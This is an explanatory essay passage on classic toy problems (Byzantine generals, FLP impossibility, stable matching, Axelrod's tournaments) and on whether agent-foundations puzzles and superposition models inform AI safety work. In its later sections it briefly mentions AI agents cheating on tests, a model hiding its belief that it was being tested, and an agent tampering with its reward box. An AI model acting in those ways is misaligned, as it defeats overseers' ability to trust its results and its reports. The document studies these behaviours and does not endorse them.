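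The collision in Life fits this view, since we can call either pattern the agent. But a frame doesn't change what would happen in other circumstances. If the glider starts one cell to the left, the eater doesn't survive, whichever pattern we call the agent. Cotler and colleagues' restriction on translations suggests a way to rule out the worst frames. If describing a rock's behaviour as the pursuit of a goal takes more work than predicting it directly, the goal probably comes from the description rather than the rock.

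## Toy problems that changed computer networks and markets

Most puzzles about agency are too recent for anyone to know how they will affect working systems. Computer scientists and economists have used toy problems for longer, and we know how some of those problems affected real networks and labour markets.

### Two generals

Two armies stand on opposite sides of a valley with their enemy between them. They win only if both attack at the same time, and their generals can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive. *The Two Generals Problem* (Kuhn, 2015), a university lecture, lists real versions, such as two friends planning an evening over an unreliable messaging service, or computers in a network deciding whether to commit a database transaction (make its changes permanent).

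The generals want a procedure under which neither ever attacks alone, both attack if every message arrives, and neither attacks if no message arrives. No such procedure exists:

1. Suppose there is one, and take a case in which both attack.
2. Find the last message to arrive before the attack, say from general A to general B. Now imagine that this message and all later ones go missing.
3. A receives exactly the same messages as before, so A still attacks.
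4. A must not attack alone, so B attacks too.
5. Both therefore attack with one message fewer. Repeating steps 2 to 4 removes the other messages one by one.
6. In the end both attack although no message arrived, which contradicts the third requirement.

Extra confirmations don't help, because whoever sends the last one never learns whether it arrived.

Real networks operate without certainty about delivery. Under TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, the sender numbers the data and resends any piece that the receiver doesn't acknowledge. If the connection breaks, the sender may never learn whether the last piece arrived. The textbook chapter *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* precisely defines reliable delivery for computers that may crash and explains the handshake that opens a TCP connection.

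Repetition can also make failure rare. If each messenger has a 10% chance of capture, A can send three with the time of the attack and then attack regardless. A then attacks alone only once in a thousand times (0.1³).

Databases usually drop the deadline instead. When a bank transfer involves two databases, one coordinator decides whether it goes through, and each database that has agreed to the transfer waits until it receives the decision. Neither ever commits alone, but a database that loses contact after agreeing but before the decision arrives may wait indefinitely.

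### Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, made the messengers reliable and some of the generals traitors. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to each other. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two conditions, whatever the traitors do:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

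A traitor stands for a faulty component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a computer system.

With three generals, a single traitor is enough to make reliable agreement impossible. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received an order to retreat must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

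With four generals there is a solution. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander's order was, and then follows the majority of the three versions. Suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenants 1 and 3 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat:

| | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat, attack | attack |
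| Lieutenant 2 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |

All three attack. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who reports "retreat", the other two lieutenants each still have two "attack" messages and one "retreat".

Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. If 3*m* were enough, three generals could each simulate *m* of them, and a single traitor among the three would control only *m* of the simulated generals. The three could then cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

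Lamport and colleagues also traced the difficulty to a traitor's ability to misreport what someone else said. It remains even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, so it doesn't come from the demand for exact agreement. The difficulty disappears if the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, because Lieutenant 2 could then show Lieutenant 1 the signed order to retreat, which would expose the commander.

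The work grew out of a practical problem at SRI, the research institute where all three authors worked. In the 1970s SRI designed an experimental computer for NASA called SIFT, which was meant to control aircraft. Several processors did the same calculation and took a majority vote on the result. Voting only works if all the working processors start from the same input, but a faulty sensor can send a weak signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Connecting all the processors to one wire doesn't help, because they can still read its signal differently.

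The number of messages the original algorithm needs grows rapidly, as (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *m* − 1) for *n* generals of whom *m* are traitors. This is 6 for one traitor among four, 120 for two among seven and 3,024 for three among ten. In 1999 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a much more efficient protocol, which also needs 3*m* + 1 computers to cope with *m* faulty ones. They used it to run a file system that was only about 3% slower than a standard one without such protection.

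Later protocols of this type now run many of the shared ledgers behind digital currencies. On Ethereum, for example, a block of transactions becomes final once the holders of two-thirds of the currency deposited for voting have approved it. Bitcoin, which the blog post *Quote of the day* (2014) credits with a decentralized solution to the Byzantine generals problem, solves a different version of it. Anyone may join without identification, agreement becomes more and more probable but never certain, and the system relies on honest users having most of the computing power.

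### Agreement without clocks

A traitorous commander may send no order. The lieutenants retreat by default once they know that no order is coming. Real computers detect a missing message with a time-out, which requires an upper limit on how long messages take and clocks that roughly agree.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied a model in which several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of the two. No process sends false messages and every message eventually arrives, but delays have no limit, and one process may stop without warning. The others can't tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions.

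Call the system undecided if it could still end in either decision. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Some starting position is undecided. Otherwise there would be two starting positions that lead to different decisions and differ in the value of only one process. If that process stopped before doing anything, the others couldn't tell the two positions apart, so they would reach the same decision in both.
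2. From any undecided position, we can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system undecided. Otherwise the decision would depend on the order of two steps. If different processes took those steps, the order would make no difference. If the same process took both, it could stop before telling anyone which came first, and the others would have to decide without knowing.
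3. So an unlucky order of deliveries can keep the system undecided forever, even if every message arrives and no process actually stops.

Fischer and colleagues stressed that this doesn't make agreement impossible in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1 instead of in every possible run.

In 1983 Michael Ben-Or had the computers toss coins, so that an unlucky order of deliveries would almost certainly not last forever. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer assumed that a network may be unreliable for an unknown time but eventually delivers messages within some time limit. Castro and Liskov's protocol relies on a similar assumption, but only to make progress. Late messages can delay the healthy computers' decisions but can't make those decisions conflict.

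### Dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers illustrate another way a system can get stuck. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can get a second fork, and they all starve unless someone puts a fork down. This is a deadlock, in which every member of a group waits for something that another member holds.

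One fix is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have everyone pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. In a deadlock, all five philosophers would each hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one. This can't happen, because one of them would have to be holding fork 5, and whoever holds fork 5 already has both forks and can eat.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of philosophers or the shape of the table, so programmers can use it wherever programs need exclusive access to several files or records. The Linux operating system includes a tool that warns its developers when their code requests such access in an inconsistent order. The rule is less convenient when the files or records a program will need aren't known in advance, since the program may have to release the ones it holds and start again.

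In notes on the Byzantine generals paper, Lamport writes that the dining philosophers received much more attention than they deserved because they came with a cute story. He thinks the readers/writers problem, in which some programs read shared data while others change it, illustrates the same principles and matters much more in practice. Lamport concluded that a story is the best way to attract attention to a problem, and wrote the 1982 paper mainly to give his own problem a new name. (The generals were originally Albanian, since Albania was then so closed that he expected nobody to object. A colleague pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere.)

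Stories don't always help. Brandeis University's *The Stuff of Genius* recounts that Lamport presented a later agreement protocol as the history of a parliament on the Greek island of Paxos, whose members kept leaving on business. Readers found the story distracting, and the paper he submitted in 1990 wasn't published until 1998. Paxos still became one of the standard protocols for keeping copies of data consistent. Fame is therefore a poor measure of a toy problem's practical importance.

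### Stable matching

In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962), Gale and Shapley studied how to pair the members of two groups, such as students and colleges. An assignment is unstable if a student and a college that aren't matched would both prefer each other to what they got, because they could then make their own arrangement. They proved that a stable assignment always exists and gave a procedure for finding one.

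Here is an invented example with three doctors and three hospitals that each have one post. The lists run from first choice to last:

- Ana: City, Lake, Hill. Ben: City, Hill, Lake. Cal: Lake, City, Hill.
- City: Cal, Ben, Ana. Lake: Ana, Cal, Ben. Hill: Ana, Ben, Cal.

Each doctor applies to the first hospital on their list. Each hospital tentatively keeps the best application so far and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors then apply to their next choice.

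| Round | New applications | Applications on hold afterwards | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to City, Cal to Lake | Ben at City, Cal at Lake | Ana |
| 2 | Ana to Lake | Ben at City, Ana at Lake | Cal |
| 3 | Cal to City | Cal at City, Ana at Lake | Ben |
| 4 | Ben to Hill | Cal at City, Ana at Lake, Ben at Hill | nobody |

Ben would rather work at City, but City prefers Cal. More generally, if a doctor prefers another hospital to the one they got, they have already applied there, and the hospital rejected them for someone it liked better. A hospital only replaces an applicant with one it prefers, so it won't want the rejected doctor back.

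The result can depend on which side proposes. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, three men have different first choices among three women, and each woman ranks last the man who ranks her first. If the men propose, every man gets his first choice and every woman her last, and if the women propose, the reverse happens. Gale and Shapley proved that this procedure always gives the proposing side its best stable assignment.

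Having two sides also matters. Suppose four boys have to share two rooms. The first likes the second best, the second likes the third best, the third likes the first best, and all three like the fourth boy least. No arrangement is stable, because whoever shares with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two will always prefer him to his present roommate.

Gale and Shapley admitted that they had "entered the world of mathematical make-believe" by the time they discussed marriage, but they hoped some of their ideas might be useful for real college admissions.

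### The medical match

American hospitals were already using an equivalent procedure. By the 1940s, they were competing for new doctors so fiercely that many signed contracts two years before the job began. In the early 1950s they set up a clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program, which collects ranked lists from both sides and computes the assignment. Its original method, from 1951, gave the same results as Gale and Shapley's procedure with the hospitals proposing. Their theory explained why the existing method worked. British medical markets later supported this explanation, since stable methods succeeded there and unstable ones failed.

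In the mid-1990s many medical students came to believe that the match favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. The clearinghouse asked the economist Alvin Roth to design a new algorithm. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, report that none of the available theorems applied directly to this market, but many of the counterexamples did. One reason was that about 4% of applicants took part as couples who wanted jobs near each other.

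The theorem that a stable matching always exists can fail when a couple looks for jobs together, as a small invented case shows. Two hospitals, City and Lake, have one post each. Dana and Eli, a couple, will accept jobs only if Dana works at City and Eli at Lake. Fay, who is single, likes City best and Lake second. City prefers Dana to Fay, and Lake prefers Fay to Eli.

1. If the couple get both posts, Fay has no job. Lake prefers Fay to Eli, so Fay takes Eli's post.
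2. Dana won't stay at City alone and leaves. Fay moves to City.
3. Lake now has a vacancy, and City prefers Dana to Fay, so the couple get both posts again.

No assignment is stable. Gale and Shapley's proof fails here because a hospital can involuntarily lose an applicant it was holding and then regret having rejected others.

Theory couldn't predict how often this would happen, so Roth and Peranson ran their new algorithm, in which the applicants propose, on the lists that people had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Each year had more than 20,000 applicants. The algorithm always found a stable assignment. Switching from the old algorithm would have changed the result for only 14 to 21 applicants a year, about 0.1%. At most 22 applicants in any year could have gained by cutting their lists short under the old algorithm, and at most 9 under the new one.

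They then looked for the reason in simulated markets without couples. If 1,000 applicants with unrelated preferences could each interview for all 1,000 posts, more than 90% of them would get a different job depending on which side proposed. But real applicants interview at only a few places. When each applicant has 15 interviews and there are more than 10,000 posts, the share falls below 0.1%, similar to the share in the real data.

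The clearinghouse first used the new algorithm in March 1998. Kojima, Pathak and Roth later proved, in *Matching with Couples*, that a large market is very likely to have a stable assignment if it has relatively few couples and people's lists are short compared with the size of the market. A stable assignment existed in every year of their data on the job market for psychologists.

### Axelrod's tournaments

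Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Unlike the programs that read each other's code, these had access only to past moves. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, and the highest total score won.

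The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner of the 14 entries, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs, although the entrants knew the earlier result. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy never defects first, retaliates promptly, forgives, doesn't try to outdo its partner and is simple. Many people took this as advice for conflicts between people and between countries.

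Later work narrowed that lesson. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from the first tournament to test another format. They divided the 14 entries and a program that played at random into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while two other programs won 30% and 25%. In a contest limited to the eight programs that were never the first to defect, tit for tat tied for last place. It had won the original tournament largely because of how the programs fared against two less cooperative entries.

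Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's result wasn't a fluke, but a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. In a larger field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries.

Errors hurt tit for tat even more. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another error occurs. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all moves at random, tit for tat dropped out of the top ten.

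Some of Axelrod's conclusions held up better than tit for tat's win. Even in the wider field, the top strategies cooperated strongly with each other, although they also appeared to exploit weaker ones. The tournaments support the idea that repeated contact can make cooperation worthwhile, but not tit for tat as a general rule.

### Conditions of transfer

These histories suggest three conditions for applying a toy problem's result to a real setting. The first is that someone can list the assumptions behind the result and check whether they hold there. Lamport and colleagues assumed that messages arrive correctly, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that the receiver can detect a missing one. They explained what each assumption requires of real hardware. For instance, a broken line between two processors counts as a broken processor, and fixed wiring stops a faulty processor from impersonating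 a healthy one. An engineer can check these assumptions for a particular aircraft. A diplomat can't do the same for tit for tat, because its victory depended on which other programs entered, and the diplomat has no list of the strategies that other countries might use.

A result must also hold without the assumptions that the real system violates. Roth and Peranson compare market design to building suspension bridges. The simple theory of a bridge involves only gravity and perfectly rigid beams, but real bridges are also affected by metal fatigue, soil and wind. Some of these complications hardly matter, while others will bring the bridge down, and engineers can't use the simple theory to work out which ones matter. Couples turned out to be a harmless complication in the medical match, but occasional errors were a serious problem for tit for tat.

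So researchers have to test the result in the target, or on data from it, as they still do for the medical match. In *Early vs Single Match in the Transition to Residency*, Ashlagi, Love and colleagues (2023) used data from the match to simulate a proposed early round of acceptances. Their simulation of the ordinary match reproduced the real outcome for at least 98.7% of applicants in every year, which is a good reason to trust it. The early round would have left many applicants and hospitals preferring each other to the partners they were assigned.

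A solution that works under harsh conditions also works under milder ones, so a protocol that copes with traitors can also cope with computers that merely stop. Impossibility results transfer in the opposite direction, because a task that is impossible under mild conditions is also impossible under harsher ones. To make their impossibility result apply widely, Fischer and colleagues assumed mild conditions. In their model, every message arrives exactly once, no process sends false information, and only one process ever has to decide. Their result therefore also holds for networks that lose messages.

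Engineers can implement a toy problem's solution, but they have to work around an impossibility result. The proof helps because it shows exactly which combination of assumptions and requirements is impossible. Agreement among three generals becomes possible with a fourth general or with signatures, and agreement without clocks becomes possible with coin tosses or some limit on delays. Each workaround has a drawback, which engineers can then weigh.

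An impossibility proof also needs only one bad case, and it doesn't show how often that case occurs. The order of deliveries that keeps Fischer and colleagues' processes undecided would be extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance, and the couples who could have prevented a stable match never did so in Roth and Peranson's data. Low odds are less reassuring when a system may be attacked, because an attacker can deliberately cause the bad case.

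## The argument over whether agency puzzles bear on real AI systems

The Byzantine generals problem came from engineers who were building an aircraft computer and needed an answer. The puzzles about agency have no such origin, since nobody was building a robot that searches for proofs about banknotes. Researchers who study them still think they matter for the safety of AI systems. Their case has three premises:

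1. If researchers can't say how to do a task even with unlimited computing power, they don't understand the task.
2. Researchers can't say how an agent in the world should choose or pursue a goal, and the trouble lies in their idea of agency, not in one formal system.
3. Removing this confusion would change how people build or check powerful AI systems.

### What unlimited computing power leaves unsolved

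The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has chosen its problems by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. *MIRI's Approach* defends this method with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move has to follow from any other. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer could finish that search, and the chess computer Deep Blue didn't win a match against the world champion until 1997. But someone who shared Poe's confusion would not have been ready to write a practical chess program.

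MIRI argues that we are in Poe's position with the diamond maximizer, since nobody could program it even on a computer the size of Jupiter. Answering questions about pictures is different. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks about them and scores the answers. A cut-down AIXI could learn to score well by treating every short enough program as a possible model of the box. (If the agent could damage the box, its best plan might be to break it open and change the score.)

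One objection is that people take the ten dollars without any theory of counterfactuals, and so do language models trained on what people write. This removes one possible reason for studying the puzzles, because engineers don't have to solve them to build a machine that chooses well. It doesn't refute the premise, which is about understanding rather than ability. Demski and Garrabrant even take people's success as a sign that human decisions involve something nobody has yet described.

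Nate Soares accepts that engineers could reach human-level AI by trial and error, without coherent concepts of optimization, and considers this a danger. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet it produced people who use birth control. A company that trains a powerful system by similar trial and error may also produce one with unintended goals.

Assuming unlimited computing power may also create difficulties of its own, as the infinite rotor did. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is for understanding something that also occurs in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but grant that whatever makes a model impossible to run may also make it too unlike its subject. They think AIXI has this fault, because an agent smaller than its world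 faces several problems that AIXI doesn't face even approximately. So it is safe to assume unlimited computing power only for puzzles that persist when the agent's resources are limited. The five-and-ten problem is one of these, because of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

### Momentum or fitness

Ngo, who criticized Flint's hypothesis about the Game of Life, has also questioned whether there is a theory of agency to find. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write an equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on the whole animal and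 its surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, the five-and-ten problem may show only that neat formal systems describe intelligence poorly.

Christiano seems to hold a similar view. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) cites Jessica Taylor's summary of his opinions, which includes his expectation that the details of good reasoning will be "messy".

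Demski replied that fitness supports his own side. Nobody has an equation for it, yet the theory of evolution explains similarities between animals that would otherwise be mysterious. Rice and Manheim also quote Demski as doubting that there is a true rationality, or a true decision theory, "out there in the world". He works on the puzzles because he is still confused after giving up that idea.

Ngo then restated the disagreement as one about extreme cases. "Perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, even to someone who understands evolution, and perhaps "perfect rationality" doesn't either. If so, researchers should begin with how intelligence works in the cases we have, much as people learned how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew about electrons. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction already moves away from the perfect reasoner, since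 it describes how a limited reasoner improves.

Ngo now holds something close to the view he once criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that agency follows the same principles at every scale, so what people learn about markets, societies and governments can help with the technical problem of aligning AI. According to the wiki page, the participants don't agree on what the dispute is about, which may be why the debate has settled so little.

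The better evidence for the second premise is that the five-and-ten problem reappeared when researchers replaced proofs with probabilities, so it isn't just a quirk of formal logic. This doesn't show that the problem applies to agents in general. A small circle of people designed nearly all of the agents studied, and nearly all of those agents choose by computing an explicit value for each action, which a trained network may not do.

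### What clearer concepts would be good for

Even people who defend this research disagree about how it would help. Rice and Manheim sort their arguments into four:

| Argument | What the research should lead to | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | some useful knowledge about how AI can fail | it may speed up AI more than it makes AI safer |
| Deconfusion | clearer concepts for people who build and check AI | loose concepts may be too weak to build on, and other research also clears up confusion |
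| Precise specification | a theory exact enough to build at least one safe system | good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to use |
| Prediction | a theory that roughly predicts any agent, including a trained network | the same objections, with a harder target |

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thinks decision theory has the incidental benefit of helping people understand failures that come from flawed decision procedures. But he no longer works on decision theory, and one reason he has given is that the work could speed up AI.

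Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two more levels of theory or engineering on top of it. Their example is economics, where a precise theory would lead from individual preferences to trade, then to markets, then to inflation and recessions. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expects that MIRI's theories will never be precise in this sense. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even a precise theory would help. He noted that AIXI is very close to this kind of work and doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

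John Wentworth is one of the few people who aim for prediction. He wants a theory like statistical mechanics, which explains how heat and gases behave. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics instead, but in practice they could predict very little of interest that way.

MIRI's own researchers have mostly argued for deconfusion, and Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is the best-known version of that argument. In it, people want to fly to the Moon but know neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Most of them assume that a pilot can point the craft at the Moon and steer. A few theorists instead ask how fast an ideal cannonball would have to travel to circle a perfectly round Earth with no air. Nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, but anyone who could plot a course there would find the cannonball question easy, so it is alarming that the theorists can't answer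 it.

Demski and Garrabrant use the analogy to correct a common misreading, that they are predicting future machines will be "bad at counterfactuals", or even that engineers will write them in formal logic. In most cases, they don't try to connect a puzzle to any particular failure. They think the five-and-ten problem shows that our basic concepts of agency don't fit agents that are part of their world. They would prefer that builders of powerful systems not rely on those concepts, and they doubt that ordinary work on more capable systems will fix the concepts.

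This defence answers people who object that no real robot would take the five. It also makes the research harder to judge, because a claim that predicts no particular failure can't be refuted by the absence of one. The rocket analogy doesn't solve this problem, because people dispute whether safe AI depends on a theory of agency the way a flight to the Moon depends on mechanics. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that even rocket engineers had to solve many problems besides the theoretical ones, several of them at least as hard.

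MIRI gives a reason to think that testing alone won't make a powerful system safe. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested it on a simulated board without radio waves, they would never have noticed that it depended on the computer.

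The example supports the view that people need to understand what a search has found. But the engineers in this case needed to know a fact about radio, which no theory of agency would have supplied. People who share Christiano's picture of messy reasoning expect most failures of trained systems to be like this, caused by the training data, the rewards and the surroundings. The AI agents that cheat on their tests fit that expectation so far, since what they read as they work strongly affects how often they cheat.

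### Changes of direction

MIRI published its first research agenda on these problems in 2014. By 2018 it had added a second line of work, which Soares described as using software to work on the same confusions. Its researchers wrote programs to test their intuitions. They also looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They wanted to build optimizing systems that people could understand and direct. MIRI kept most of the details private. Soares guessed that most outsiders would still see the work as "of academic interest but of no practical interest".

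In the same year, MIRI also described its recent public results as relatively small compared with two papers it expected soon. One of these, published in 2019, was about how training can produce a system with goals of its own. Because it dealt with learned systems rather than agents that search for proofs, it is one of the clearer links between this research and ordinary machine learning.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the newer line of work had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment work had started too late. These decisions count against the third premise more than the other two. A theory of agency can change how people build powerful AI only if it is ready before they build it, and MIRI, which had argued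 hardest for the theory, no longer expected it in time.

Other researchers have continued this work. Altair, whose list of test cases for "optimization" includes a bottle cap, runs a small research group, Dovetail. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* gives the group's mission as making powerful AI safer through foundational mathematics about the nature of AI agents. The 2025 work on embedded versions of AIXI and the 2026 tests of infra-Bayesian agents belong to the same tradition, although most of the researchers involved work outside Dovetail.

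In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair argues that the field is neither quite mathematics, whose axioms don't need to match anything real, nor quite science, which starts from an observation to be explained. He finds it hard to think of an experiment relevant to his own work. A critic in the discussion answered that people need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework describes something real. Another reader cited Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. The critic replied that such theories became credible later, when people compared them with experiments and threw out the mistaken ones.

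### A toy model checked against trained networks

Research on neural networks offers a case where people could make that comparison. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a toy model of superposition. Superposition means that a network stores more features (things it keeps track of) than it has room to store separately. Their tiny networks had to squeeze a list of features *x* into a shorter list of internal values and then reconstruct it:

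$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

The matrix *W* compresses the list, its transpose expands it again, *b* is a constant adjustment, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

A small invented example shows how superposition can reduce error. Two features are each either on (1) or off (0), and the network has one internal value. It stores *x*₁ − *x*₂ and decodes a positive value as feature 1 and a negative value as feature 2. This works unless both features are on, when they cancel out and the network outputs that both are off, a squared error of 2. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, both are on once in 10,000 cases, so the average error is 0.0002. A network that stored one feature and ignored the other would have an average error of about 0.01. If each feature were on 90% of the time, storing both would be the worse choice.

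Elhage and colleagues found that their networks did switch to sharing once the features were rare enough. This suggested why many neurons in large networks seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the network had combined these features only because they seldom occur together, researchers could learn little by studying the neuron alone. They therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the features.

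Later work on language models supports parts of this account. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one of its consequences. If features share room, some connections between them should be useless or harmful by-products of that sharing. Anthropic's researchers had found such connections in another toy model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had seen many connections that went unused across millions of pieces of text, but they had no further evidence that these were by-products. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a small language model with a single layer and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. Four years after the original toy model, researchers still needed a very small network to examine this consequence closely.

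Other researchers now doubt that superposition explains the confusing neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, returns to InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence. He had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that the neurons were confusing because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it.

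Goodfire makes a similar claim about language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes the evidence. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have one identifiable function. testingthewaters finds the work convincing in many ways but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

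Cammarata's result is compatible with the toy model, which correctly describes what a small network does when it has too little room for its features and those features are rare. The inference that large networks had confusing neurons for the same reason was doubtful. A toy model can show that a cause is sufficient for an effect, but researchers have to study the real system to find out whether that cause produces the effect there.

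In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives mainly practical reasons. The team needs to investigate misbehaviour now, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

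One of the newer methods makes little use of the picture in the toy model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The method doesn't require anyone to list the model's features first. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly.

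This change of priorities suggests that a sound toy model of one mechanism gave researchers only part of a working account of large networks, and too little for the safety work they needed to do. It does not settle whether superposition exists.

### How the puzzles fare on the conditions for transfer

The histories of networks and markets suggest that a result transfers to a real system when people can check its assumptions there, when it holds without the assumptions that fail there, and when someone has tested it on that system. Researchers have checked the superposition model in all three ways, with mixed results, but have done much less to check the agency puzzles.

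The puzzles' assumptions are at least explicit. For example, the agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its own program and acts on proofs, and today's language models don't choose this way. Both this problem and Troll Bridge still partly arise when the agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, though Troll Bridge does so only for a kind of agent that trained models probably don't resemble.

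Tests on real systems are the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have put Newcomb-like questions to language models and built small versions of the delusion box, but they have done little similar work on the anvil problem, Troll Bridge or the five-and-ten problem. A simple experiment on the five-and-ten problem would be to tell a model, truthfully, that it nearly always picks one of two options, and then measure whether its estimate of the other option's value falls for no good reason. A positive result would show that the fault the puzzle describes can occur in a system that wasn't designed to illustrate it.

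The argument for deconfusion is that it will produce better concepts. A negative result wouldn't settle this, because the argument doesn't predict any particular failure. The fair test is whether people who build or check AI systems come to use the concepts. Deep Blue's designers used Shannon's idea of searching a tree of moves, and the idea of superposition led researchers to build sparse autoencoders. Logical induction and functional decision theory have had no comparable use so far.
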